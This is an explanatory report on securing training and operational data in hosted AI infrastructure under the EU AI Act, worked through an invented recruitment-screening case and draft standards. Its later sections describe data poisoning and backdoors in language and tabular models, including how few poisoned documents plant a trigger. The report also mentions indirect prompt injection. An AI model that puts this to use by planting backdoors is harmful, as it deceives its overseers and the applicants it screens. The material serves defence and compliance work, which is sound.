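# Protecting training and operational data in hosted AI infrastructure under the EU AI Act

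## What data does a hosted AI system hold, and who can reach it?

To train a machine-learning model, engineers feed example data to a program that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers fit the examples. People then use the model on new cases. Training and using a model take a lot of storage and many specialised processors, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs). Organisations without enough of either rent them from a host, a company that runs the storage, the computers or a whole AI platform for others. The host's customers, called tenants, usually share its machines with one another.

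The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A host can be neither, even though the computing industry calls hosts "cloud providers".

In an invented example, a software company sells employers a system that screens job applicants. Such a system is high-risk under the Act, so the Act's strictest product requirements apply to it. The company keeps 2 million past applications in a host's storage. It uses them on rented GPUs to fine-tune a language model, which means further training a model someone else has already trained, for the company's own task. The running system logs its decisions and reads an index of documents, such as job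 descriptions and the employers' hiring criteria. A program updates the index every night. In a separate store, the company holds a small set of sensitive data about applicants, such as their ethnic origin, to test whether the system treats some groups worse than others. The company is the host's tenant and the provider under the Act, and the employers are deployers.

### From collection to deletion

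An AI system's data are easier to follow than the stages of its life, for which there is no single agreed list. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in four countries, has six stages, from planning to monitoring. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European Standard, has five phases and ends with disposal.

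The job applications come from the employers' own archives, and the company may buy more from a data vendor. They go into the host's storage, where staff or an outside firm clean them and label each one to show whether the applicant got an interview. Everyone who labels the records can read them and can usually change them. The NSA recommends saving each lasting change as a new entry, with a note of what changed, so that the older version is kept.

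During training, a program copies the applications from storage to the rented machines, loads them into memory in batches, and saves copies of the half-trained model along the way. The data are now in several places, and the model also contains traces of them. ETSI requires developers to keep separate environments for this work and allows non-public training data only in those environments. Engineers then test the model on applications it has not seen.

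When an applicant submits a CV, the system searches the index for relevant passages, then gives the CV and those passages to the model, which returns a score. ETSI also requires the system's operator to log the actions of the system and its users. If the log includes the CV, the company has a second archive of personal data, which grows every day. Recruiters sometimes overrule a score, and the company may use their corrections in the next round of training. The NSA wants such feedback to have the same security as training data because it ends up in the model.

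Deletion is harder for a tenant than for an organisation with its own server room. Before a drive is reused, the NSA advises its owner to overwrite it, erase it block by block, or destroy the key that makes its contents readable. A tenant has no direct access to the drive, so it must either trust the host to erase it or encrypt the data itself and destroy its own key. Deleting an application from the main store does not remove it from backups or logs, or undo what the model has already learned from it.

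### What the Act calls these data

The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page in its online edition of the Act, contains four definitions that matter here.

- **Training data** are "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters". The learnable parameters are the numbers that the training program adjusts.
- **Validation data** serve to evaluate the trained system and to tune what the program does not learn by itself, such as how many times it goes through the examples. One purpose is to prevent overfitting, where a model fits its examples so closely that it does badly on new cases. Validation data may be a separate set or a part of the training set.
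- **Testing data** provide an independent evaluation, to confirm that the system performs as expected before it goes on the market or into service.
- **Input data** are whatever the system receives, or acquires directly, and bases an output on.

The 2 million applications are training data even though the company only uses them for fine-tuning. *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a draft standard that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have put out for comment, treats fine-tuning data as a subset of training data. A new applicant's CV is input data. On a natural reading, the passages from the nightly index are input data too.

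The decision log fits none of the four definitions, and neither do the recruiters' corrections until someone trains or tests with them. This report uses "operational data" for everything a running system reads or collects, which covers inputs, retrieved documents, user feedback and logs. The Act has no such general category. Its term "sensitive operational data" covers only police and prosecution data whose disclosure could endanger criminal proceedings. The distinctions matter legally because the Act's data governance duties apply to training, validation and testing sets, while the log and the index fall under other provisions, if any.

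The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, did not change the data definitions but added Article 4a, on sensitive data for bias tests. The company may use its small set only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to authorised people, document that access, and keep other parties from accessing the data. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The ban on access by other parties is awkward when the data are stored on another company's machines.

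### Three kinds of hosting

How much of this the host can see or change depends on what the tenant rents. With rented machines, the tenant gets computing power and storage and installs its own software. With a managed machine-learning platform, the tenant supplies data and settings, and the host's software trains the model and runs it. In the third arrangement, the tenant sends text to the host's model through a programming interface and gets an answer back, without ever handling the model itself.

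| | Rented machines | Managed platform | Model behind an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant controls | Operating system, training code, model, data, user accounts | Data, training settings, user accounts, its own application | What it sends, user accounts, its own application |
| The host controls | Buildings, hardware, the software that divides machines among tenants | All of that, plus the operating system and the training software | All of that, plus the model and the data behind it |
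| In the recruitment case | The host stores the applications and supplies GPUs | The host's software also reads the applications in order to train | The host's model receives each CV as the tenant sends it |

Microsoft, one of the largest hosts, classifies hosted AI slightly differently, as infrastructure, platform or finished service. It counts its own model interface, Azure OpenAI Service, as a platform. On infrastructure, Microsoft leaves the security of models, data and applications to the customer. With a finished service, the customer still manages how people use it and secures the data that go in and come out. In all three classes, the customer owns its data and its identities (the accounts through which people and programs log in), and Microsoft holds the customer responsible for protecting both.

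Microsoft advises organisations to begin with finished services because these leave the customer the least to design and secure. This is sound advice for a company with no security staff, though Microsoft sells such services. But a tenant that runs less of the system can inspect less of it, and the host handles more of the tenant's data in readable form.

Unless special hardware keeps them out, the host's administrators can in principle read whatever is in a rented machine's memory. They run the layer beneath the operating system, so they have this access even if the tenant controls everything from the operating system upwards.

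### Poisoning, tampering and loss of confidentiality

Data poisoning means adding or altering data so that a system that learns from or reads the data behaves as the attacker wants. For example, an attacker might add a few hundred fake job applications to the training set, all containing the same odd phrase and labelled "invite to interview". The model may learn to treat the phrase as a sign of a good candidate. The attacker's friends can then put the phrase in their CVs to improve their chances, while the model screens everyone else normally. Hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger is called a backdoor.

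According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the data that the finished model receives. NIST calls the latter "testing data", while the Act calls it "input data". In recruitment, anybody can supply input data by applying for a job. The CEN-CENELEC draft extends the term "poisoning" beyond the training set to data that a system uses or retrieves while running, so a false document in the nightly index counts.

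Tampering is unauthorised change to data already accepted into storage. It can be used to poison a training set, but someone could also delete log entries that document a discriminatory decision, or swap the testing data so that a faulty system passes. A check for changes to stored data will not detect records that were poisoned at the source, because they were already false when they arrived.

An attacker can breach confidentiality by copying the applications out of storage. Even an attacker who can only query the model may be able to work out whether a given person's application was in the training set, or reconstruct part of it. NIST notes that this can work even when the training data stayed secret during training.

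NIST and the CEN-CENELEC draft both cover only attacks that exploit features specific to AI, and leave the security of the underlying infrastructure to other standards. This division makes sense for standards writers, but it leaves a gap for tenants, because a conventional attack on the infrastructure can also poison a model. For example, an attacker could log into the storage with a stolen password and rewrite labels.

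### Who could do it

**An outside supplier of data** acts before the tenant has any control. The supplier may be a vendor, a labelling firm, or the publisher of a free data set. Even an honest supplier can deliver tampered data. Some published data sets are lists of web links, and the NSA points out that anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace its content. For one large image collection, enough domains to poison it effectively cost about $60. NIST also describes "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker supplies only the content and someone else labels it correctly.

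A thief with stolen credentials can do whatever the account's owner can do. If the stolen account is the one that updates the document index and has no other rights, the damage should be limited to the index. An engineer's account may give the thief access to the training set, the model and the logs.

**Another tenant** has no right to any of the data but may be using the same processor. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how hosts run language models, describes the risk. To avoid repeating calculations, the serving software keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed, which can take up tens of gigabytes per session. Some systems save memory by sharing these results between users, which may let one tenant learn what another has sent. This attacker threatens confidentiality more than integrity, and depends on a weakness in the separation between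 tenants.

**An insider at the tenant** can reach the data without exploiting a security weakness. A data engineer can read the applications, change labels and edit training code as part of the job, and knows which checks exist. The NSA tells organisations to guard against insiders from the moment the data arrive.

**An insider at the host** may have access to disks, memory and the software that separates tenants. On a managed platform the host also runs the training code, so an insider could plant a backdoor without altering any application. NIST observes that control of source code is enough to plant one, particularly where an organisation has outsourced its training.

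**A government with a legal order** differs from the others because the host lawfully cooperates with it. The order may come from a country where neither the tenant nor the applicants live, and it may forbid the host from telling the tenant. The government usually wants to obtain data rather than change them. A contract between host and tenant does not cancel the order, so the tenant's technical protection is to ensure that the host has no readable data to hand over.

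### Hashes, signatures and encryption

Most defences against these people rest on a few tools from cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. If one word changes in one of the 2 million applications, the file's fingerprint comes out completely different, so a company that recorded the old one can detect the change. The company cannot tell from the hash who made the change, and it cannot rely on the hash at all if the attacker can replace the recorded fingerprint along with the file.

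A digital signature deals with that weakness. The signer uses a secret key to compute a mark from the data, usually from their hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key approved exactly these data. An attacker who alters the file cannot produce a valid new mark without the secret key. The NSA recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises them sign the revision.

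Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the right key. It can protect data in storage, while crossing a network and, with special hardware, during processing. The protection depends on who has the key. If the host keeps the keys and decrypts files for any account with permission to open them, encryption protects against someone who steals a disk, but not against someone who logs in with a stolen password or an insider who can use the keys.

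None of the three can correct false data. If the company signs a data set that was already poisoned, the signature will only help detect later changes to the poisoned data.

The encryption that protects stored data may also be less secure than previously thought. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported on 3 December that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had confirmed a new and valid discovery affecting cryptographic algorithms now in use. The NCSC would not identify the algorithms, so tenants cannot yet tell whether their own storage relies on them. It has advised urgent action on the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. For data sets that must stay secret or verifiable for years, it would be wise to record which algorithms protect each one and to make sure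 that someone can replace those algorithms.

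## What does the EU AI Act require for the security of data sets?

The AI Act has no article on the security of data sets. For high-risk systems, the most relevant provisions are Articles 10 and 15. Article 10, on data governance, covers whether the data are good enough for the job and contains almost nothing on security. Attacks and errors in the running system fall under Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which sets no quality criteria for data sets. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 10 but not Article 15.

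### Article 10: origin, preparation and quality

Article 10 applies mainly to systems that a provider develops by training a model with data. Their training, validation and testing data sets must meet the quality criteria in paragraphs 2, 3 and 4. For systems developed without training, such as those built from hand-written rules, the criteria apply only to the testing data set.

Paragraph 2 requires data governance practices that suit the system's purpose. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport (2025), who convenes the group writing the European standard on data sets, sets out what these practices must cover. They include how the data was collected and where it came from, preparation steps such as labelling, cleaning and updating, and any biases or gaps. For personal data, they also include why it was originally collected. The recruitment company would have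 to know which employer or vendor each batch of applications came from, and that the applicants had sent them in to get a job.

Paragraph 3 requires data sets to be relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Their statistical properties must suit the people the system will be used on. Paragraph 4 adds that the data must reflect the setting in which the system will be used. Job applications from one country may be a poor basis for screening applicants in another, where school grades and job titles mean different things.

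None of these paragraphs mentions access control, encryption, backups or tampering. Article 10 includes security rules only by reference. Paragraph 1 makes the conditions in Article 4a(1) part of the quality criteria, and some of those conditions are about security, but they apply only to sensitive data used in bias tests.

### Article 15(5): attacks

Under Article 15(5), a high-risk system must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider's technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five things:

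- data poisoning, which the paragraph describes as manipulation of the training data set
- model poisoning, which is the same thing done to a pre-trained component, such as the language model that the company fine-tunes
- inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws.

Putting a false document in the nightly index is not data poisoning in the Act's sense, because it leaves the training set untouched. The general duty of resilience should still cover it, since the document changes the system's outputs. It is harder to apply that duty to someone who swaps the testing set so that a faulty model passes, because the swap misleads the company about the model without changing how the model behaves.

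The words "where appropriate" give the provider some choice of measures. The provider of a rule-based system can leave out protection against poisoned training data, because the system has no training data. The recruitment company would struggle to argue that such protection was inappropriate, because it buys applications from a vendor, lets an outside firm label them and stores them on shared machines. It could more easily justify leaving out one particular technique. CEN and CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, allows a provider to use another technique if one is not reasonably attainable, provided that it justifies the choice in its technical documentation.

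### Does Article 10 also require protection against tampering?

There is a good argument that Article 10 requires the company to protect its data sets against unnoticed changes. Suppose that in March the company checks where its 2 million applications came from, compares the applicants with the wider job market, and has staff re-read a sample of the labels. It then trains the model in May. Article 10(1) requires the company to develop the system on data sets that meet the criteria, which means the files that the training program read in May. The March checks are evidence about those files only if nothing has changed since, or if the company knows what has changed. If someone could have altered the files unnoticed, the company can no longer show that they are representative, of known origin, or as free of errors as possible.

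The wording of the standards supports this. CEN and CENELEC take their definition of integrity from ISO/IEC 27000, which defines it as the "property of accuracy and completeness". Article 10(3) requires almost the same thing, that data be complete and free of errors. Recital 67 also lists "data set integrity" among the things a provider may hire a certified outside firm to verify. Recitals help interpret an article but impose no duties of their own.

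One weakness of the argument is that a small attack hardly changes the qualities that Article 10(3) lists. If 2% of the company's labels were already wrong, that is 40,000 errors, and an attacker who flips another 500 raises the error rate only to 2.025%. The data set remains about as representative as before and would pass any ordinary quality check, yet the 500 flipped labels may be enough to plant a backdoor. Judged by error rates alone, Article 10 is better suited to gross tampering than to small, careful changes.

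Even if "to the best extent possible" is a standard of effort, as the company could argue, a provider that did not compare hashes before training did not meet it. The comparison takes little effort and would have revealed the change. The case against the company is stronger if the attacker adds 500 fake applications instead of flipping labels, because those records did not come from any employer and the company's account of its sources is therefore false. However, Article 10(2) requires practices that deal with the origin of data, and does not expressly require proof of origin for each record.

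Article 15 deals with data poisoning and Article 10 does not repeat it, but this is not very convincing evidence that the legislators meant to exclude it from Article 10. The two articles cover different things, and without Article 10 nothing would clearly protect the testing set.

On balance, Article 10 seems to require a provider to be able to detect changes to its training, validation and testing sets, but it does not prescribe how. It does little about records that were false on arrival, since they pass every check for later changes. It also gives no general protection to confidentiality, because a thief who copies the applications leaves them as accurate and representative as before. It does not cover the document index or the decision log. Authorities cannot yet enforce either article against high-risk systems, so this interpretation remains untested.

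### Is an insider at the host an "unauthorised third party"?

The Act does not define "unauthorised third party". The term clearly covers a stranger who breaks in and another tenant who gains access to the company's files. It is less clear whether it covers an administrator at the host, because the administrator has legitimate access to the machines.

In ordinary language, someone who works for neither the provider nor the deployer is a third party. The administrator is allowed to maintain the machines but not to rewrite labels in a customer's files. If authorisation depends on what people do as well as who they are, an administrator who rewrites those labels is unauthorised.

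The opposite reading borrows the definition of "third party" from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That definition excludes processors, which are organisations that handle personal data on another's behalf, and the people authorised to work under them. A host that stores applications for a customer is normally a processor. But the European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the GDPR, treats employees as third parties if they access data without permission and for purposes other than their employer's. So Article 15(5) very probably covers a malicious insider at the host.

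It is harder to say whether the Act's phrase about third parties covers the company's own data engineer. Calling an employee a third party to their employer is a stretch, even if the employee is sabotaging it. The draft from CEN and CENELEC leaves the question open, because it defines an attack as any attempt to alter, steal or misuse an asset, whoever makes it, but its introduction keeps the Act's phrase.

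This question matters less for tampering than for theft. Article 10 applies to the data sets regardless of who changed them or whether anyone meant harm. For example, if the host's backup software restores an old version of the labels by mistake, the company has the wrong data even though there was no attack. Article 10 does not cover theft.

### Risk management, documentation, logs and storage

Several other articles affect the security of data without being mainly about it.

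Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the life of the AI system. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them to an acceptable level. A poisoned training set that makes the model reject older applicants is one such risk. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider cannot choose whom the host employs, but it can reduce the risk from the host's staff by encrypting its files, so Article 9 covers that risk.

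Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before the system goes on the market. Annex IV lists the required contents, which include the provenance and main characteristics of the training data, how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data, and the cybersecurity measures. Test reports must be dated and signed. Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may now supply these elements in a simplified form, but they must still demonstrate compliance.

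The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Authorities may also demand full access to the training, validation and testing sets used in development. The provider would then have to show that the files it hands over are the ones it used. It could do this easily by recording a signed hash of each data set in the documentation, though the Act does not require this.

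Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically, so that people can trace how it worked, spot risks and monitor it after sale. These are events in the running system, such as the scoring of a CV. The article does not require a log of who opened or changed the training set, or protection against someone editing the event logs afterwards. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, but an altered log is of little use for tracing. Article 15(5) is a poor fit for log tampering too, since deleting a log entry does not alter the system's outputs.

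Article 17(1)(f) is the closest the Act comes to a rule on storing data sets. It requires the provider's quality management system to include procedures for data management, including collection, labelling, filtering, storage and retention. The company therefore needs a written procedure for the data it keeps at the host, but the article does not set a level of security. It also covers only operations performed before the system goes on the market and for that purpose, so it does not cover the nightly index update once the system is running. The Act lets providers scale their effort to their size, but even a small provider must keep the rigour and level of protection needed for compliance.

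Article 26(4) requires the deployer, here the employer, to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls them. An employer that writes the hiring criteria in the index controls those criteria. If they count as input data, the employer is responsible when they are three years out of date. Article 26(4) does not mention security, but an employer that lets anyone edit its criteria can hardly ensure that they stay relevant.

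Only recital 76 mentions the host's machines. It states that attackers can exploit weaknesses in the "underlying ICT infrastructure" as well as in the training data or the model, and that providers should take suitable security measures, "also taking into account as appropriate" that infrastructure. The recital helps interpret Article 15. A provider that protects its model but ignores the storage account holding its training data has not done what the recital describes. But the duty still falls on the provider, who may not be able to see the infrastructure at all.

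### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply to recruitment systems from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules because standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

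Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the company sells its first copy in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it can keep selling the same system to new employers without meeting Article 10 or Article 15. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for use by public authorities.

It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change. Recital 177 equates the term with "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment, but a system sold before the deadline has no such assessment. A company that retrains every year on new applications would be unwise to rely on the exemption, particularly as each retraining gives attackers another chance to poison the data.

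### Article 4a: sensitive data in bias tests

Article 4a is in a different chapter of the Act and already applies. It replaced Article 10(5), which allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to find and correct bias. Article 4a extends the permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models, under the same conditions.

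The conditions are stricter than those in Article 15, which requires only appropriate measures. The company must protect the data with "state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures", including pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes and keeping the key separately. It must also set technical limits on re-use, so that nobody can add the ethnic data to the training set for another purpose. Everyone with access must have a duty of confidentiality. The company must record why it needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

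Condition (d) causes the most trouble for a tenant. The data must not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". A tenant might breach this condition just by using a host that stores the data in readable form.

There are decent arguments that a host is not one of the "other parties". Under the GDPR, a processor acts on its customer's behalf and is not a third party, and a company may normally use one even for sensitive data. The neighbouring condition, which covers access by authorised persons under a duty of confidentiality, resembles the GDPR's rules for processors. If a host did count, many providers could not test for bias on the machines where they do all their other work, which would be odd for an article intended to make such tests possible.

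The wording suggests the opposite. The legislators could have used the GDPR term "third party" but wrote "other parties", which in ordinary language includes a separate company. The Act refers to the GDPR when it borrows a definition, as it does for personal data, but it does not do so here. Article 2(7), as amended, says that the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected "without prejudice to" Article 4a, so Article 4a may be stricter than the GDPR.

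The Act's text does not settle whether the host counts as another party. A company that wrongly assumes it does not would mishandle some of its most sensitive data, so it is safer to assume that it does. The bias-test set is small, so the company may be able to keep it on its own machine and run the tests there. Otherwise, it could encrypt the data before upload and keep the key, so that the host could not read them. This may be enough, because "otherwise accessed" suggests that the rule is about access. But the tests need readable data, so the company would have to decrypt the data somewhere the host cannot see.

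Outside auditors raise the same problem. If the company sends its data on ethnicity to a consultancy that specialises in bias, the consultancy counts as another party under the strict reading. It would be safer to have the consultants write the test and the company's own staff run it.

A standard is unlikely to settle any of this soon. Davenport explained in June 2025 that the group was not standardising the old Article 10(5) because it was a conditional permission, not a requirement. The group also had little previous work to draw on, and nobody knew how to standardise a phrase such as "strictly necessary".

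### The draft standards

Articles 10 and 15 set goals but leave the methods open. Harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write and publish at the Commission's request, are meant to supply the detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether each standard reflects the law and, if so, submits it for citation in the EU's Official Journal. Once the standard is cited, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. Providers may also prove compliance without following the standard.

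CEN and CENELEC missed both of the Commission's deadlines for the standards, first April 2025 and then August 2025. By October 2026 only the standard on quality management systems had come out, according to the latest update of the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). That standard supports Article 17, so it may help with written procedures for storage, but not with Articles 10 and 15.

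prEN 18282, on cybersecurity, is some way ahead of prEN 18284, on data sets. "prEN" marks a draft European standard. prEN 18282 went out for comment in May 2026, and CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), its catalogue entry, gave 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. In Germany, the comment period ended on 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German standards body. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still had both drafts under development in July.

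To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let a standard skip its final vote if the result of the comment stage is positive. Comments are then left for the next version. This could bring prEN 18282 into use well before December 2027, but with its known faults uncorrected. The process is also hard for outsiders to follow, since DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the process more transparent.

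#### prEN 18282 on cybersecurity

CEN and CENELEC wrote prEN 18282 to support Article 15(5). Under the standard, a provider first describes the system's circumstances and the assets that need protection. It then identifies weaknesses and threats, determines which risks matter, chooses measures, tests them and documents the results. The provider uses the findings in the risk management that Article 9 requires.

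The measures follow the five verbs of Article 15(5), and for data poisoning and confidentiality attacks the draft has a separate part for each verb. The Act does not explain how "resolve" differs from "control". CEN and CENELEC define a control as a measure that limits or contains the consequences over time, so that the system can keep running at an acceptable risk. The examples below come from the recruitment case, not the draft.

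| | Data poisoning | Confidentiality attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Let only one account write to the training set | Give users a score without detailed probabilities |
| Detect | Compare hashes before each training run | Flag an account that submits thousands of near-identical CVs |
| Respond | Stop the training run and block the account | Suspend the account |
| Resolve | Restore the clean data and retrain | Retrain the model so that it reveals less |
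| Control | Have recruiters check every score until the new model is ready | Limit the number of queries from every account |

The draft also has sections on testing resistance to poisoning and on testing confidentiality. These tests matter because a provider can easily list measures without knowing whether they work.

The draft's definition of data poisoning covers the nightly index, but its scope statement repeats the Act's narrower wording about the training set. Because a standard cannot extend the law, a provider might argue that it need not treat the index as a poisoning target, but the general duty of resilience in Article 15(5) would still apply. The draft also defines indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in a document that the system will later read.

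The draft defines a confidentiality attack more narrowly than a tenant might expect, as one that extracts, infers or reconstructs sensitive information about the training data, the model or the system's behaviour. According to a note, such attacks exploit the system's observable outputs, responses or interfaces. This description covers querying the model until it reveals an applicant's details, but not logging into the storage account and downloading all 2 million applications, which is a far larger loss.

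#### prEN 18284 on data sets

prEN 18284 is meant to support Article 10. It covers the creation and management of data sets and how to measure qualities such as representativeness, completeness and correctness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, a summary of the project. The work began in September 2024, and DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, the project's German entry, gave its number only as a planned one.

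The outline that Davenport presented in June 2025 had one section on poisoned data and another on poisoned annotations, which are the labels and notes that people add to the raw data. Separating them was sensible, because a labelling firm can poison the labels without touching any application. Both sections referred the reader to the cybersecurity standard. The outline also covered the release, maintenance and retirement of data sets, and the independence of testing data from training data.

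prEN 18282 sends the reader back in the other direction. CEN and CENELEC intend it for use with the other harmonised standards, and state that it does not replace requirements on data governance. The division is reasonable if the two standards meet in the middle. If they do not, each could leave the same task to the other. One such task is to confirm, just before training, that the files are those that passed the quality checks. This is partly a matter of data governance and partly one of security.

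Davenport's group also had trouble finding existing work to rely on. CEN and CENELEC have a separate committee for general cybersecurity, which is working on standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. But the AI Act also applies to systems outside that law, so the group could not easily use those standards.

### What a provider must prove by other means

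prEN 18282 does not cover the security of the underlying infrastructure, and a presumption of conformity reaches only as far as the standard behind it. A provider that follows prEN 18282 to the letter will therefore have no presumption for the storage, networks and machines at its host, although recital 76 expects it to take them into account.

The Digital Omnibus made an alternative way to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 more visible. Under the new Article 42(3), a high-risk system counts as meeting them if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain conditions. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first European standard for that law came out on 18 November 2026. To use this route, the provider's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act must cover the requirements of Article 15,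 and the system must still meet Article 10 separately. The route may also be unavailable to the recruitment company, since a service that employers use only through a web browser may not be a product under the Cyber Resilience Act.

If the company cannot use this route, it should be ready to show:

- who can read, change or delete each data set, including people at the host
- how the host keeps one tenant's storage and memory apart from another's
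- what stops a thief from copying the applications in bulk, or from reading the copy
- that the files used for training are the ones that passed the quality checks
- that it can restore a clean version, and that the same attacker could not also have altered the backup.

The company can answer some of these questions from its own records, such as account settings, hashes and the results of a practice restoration. Only the host can supply evidence about its administrators and how it separates tenants. The company may get this evidence through certificates, audit reports and the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires with certain suppliers. If the company has not applied harmonised standards, Annex IV requires it to describe in detail what it did instead. Stating that the host is certified would add little to that description unless the certificate covers the services that hold the data.

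The provider of a recruitment system carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the first outsider to examine this evidence may be an authority investigating a complaint, perhaps years after the training run. Evidence that the host deletes after 90 days, such as a record of who opened which file, will be gone by then unless the company has kept its own copy.

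## How much poisoned data does it take to change a model?

A few hundred poisoned records can plant a backdoor in a model trained on millions of clean ones. Reducing a model's overall performance usually takes far more poisoned records.

### What poisoned records do

Each training example pushes the numbers inside the model in some direction, and the model ends up roughly where the pushes balance. An attacker who controls some of the examples can shift that balance.

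The crudest attack is to mislabel records at random. If someone flips 20,000 of the recruitment company's 2 million labels, some good applicants will be marked "reject", but the many more still marked "interview" will counteract their effect on the model. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that modern neural networks tolerate a great deal of random label noise.

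An attacker can do more damage with the same number of records by concentrating them on similar applicants. A model that sorts applicants into two groups in effect draws a line between the groups, called the decision boundary. Wrong labels on similar applicants can move the line in one place. For example, if the attacker labels borderline applicants over 55 as rejections, the model may start to reject others like them and treat everyone else as before. In a test on 10,000 applicants, 50 extra wrong rejections would lower accuracy by half a percentage point, which is easy to mistake for chance.

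An attacker can create a backdoor with very few poisoned records. Clean records do not contain the trigger, so none of them contradict the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. Ordinary tests cannot reveal the backdoor because the test data do not contain the trigger either.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa et al., 2026) compared these attacks on two models used to detect malicious network traffic, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. Each time someone uses them, the models read 2,000 labelled rows and make predictions from those rows without further training. With 5% of the labels wrong, both models were more than 99% accurate. With 20% wrong, TabPFN-2.5 was 98.9% accurate and TabICL 88.2%. Poisoning ten rows, or 0.5%, was enough to create a backdoor. TabPFN-2.5 then classified 96% of the malicious traffic containing the trigger as harmless, and TabICL 99.7%.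 Even with 20% of the rows poisoned to create the backdoor, both models classified more than 99.8% of ordinary traffic correctly.

Nassiri and colleagues also tried to shift the boundary using only genuine, correctly labelled rows that lay close to the opposite class. This did no consistent harm, even when they made up a fifth of the rows, though other ways of selecting rows might be more effective. The parameters of such a model stay fixed, so the results are only indirect evidence about training, and the 2,000 rows may not even be "training data" under the Act's definition.

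### From a share of the data to a number of records

Researchers used to measure poisoning mainly as a share of the training data. Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023 that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a collection of 400 million captioned images, or about 40,000, by buying $60 worth of expired domains. Earlier experiments had found that this share was often enough to poison a model. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten popular data sets. If an attack's success depends on the share, larger data sets are safer because the attacker has to supply more poison.

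Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that this does not hold for simple backdoors in language models. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Larger models normally get more text, so the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed immediately by gibberish. A model with a working backdoor would write normally until it met the trigger, and then produce gibberish.

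Poisoning the training data with 250 documents worked on models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one, yet the attack worked about as well on both.

The recruitment company fine-tunes an existing model, so the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues are closer to its case. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the results:

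success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the fine-tuning set and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an attack that works 80% of the time needs about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. For a set of 2 million it gives 35, but that size is far outside the range tested, and the paper warns that other formulas could fit the same results.

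The number of poisoned examples needed to change a model depends on how the model is trained. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a backdoor that made the model switch to German took between 50 and 90 examples. Changing the learning rate, a training setting that controls how large each adjustment to the model is, could move the requirement from 20 examples to 90.

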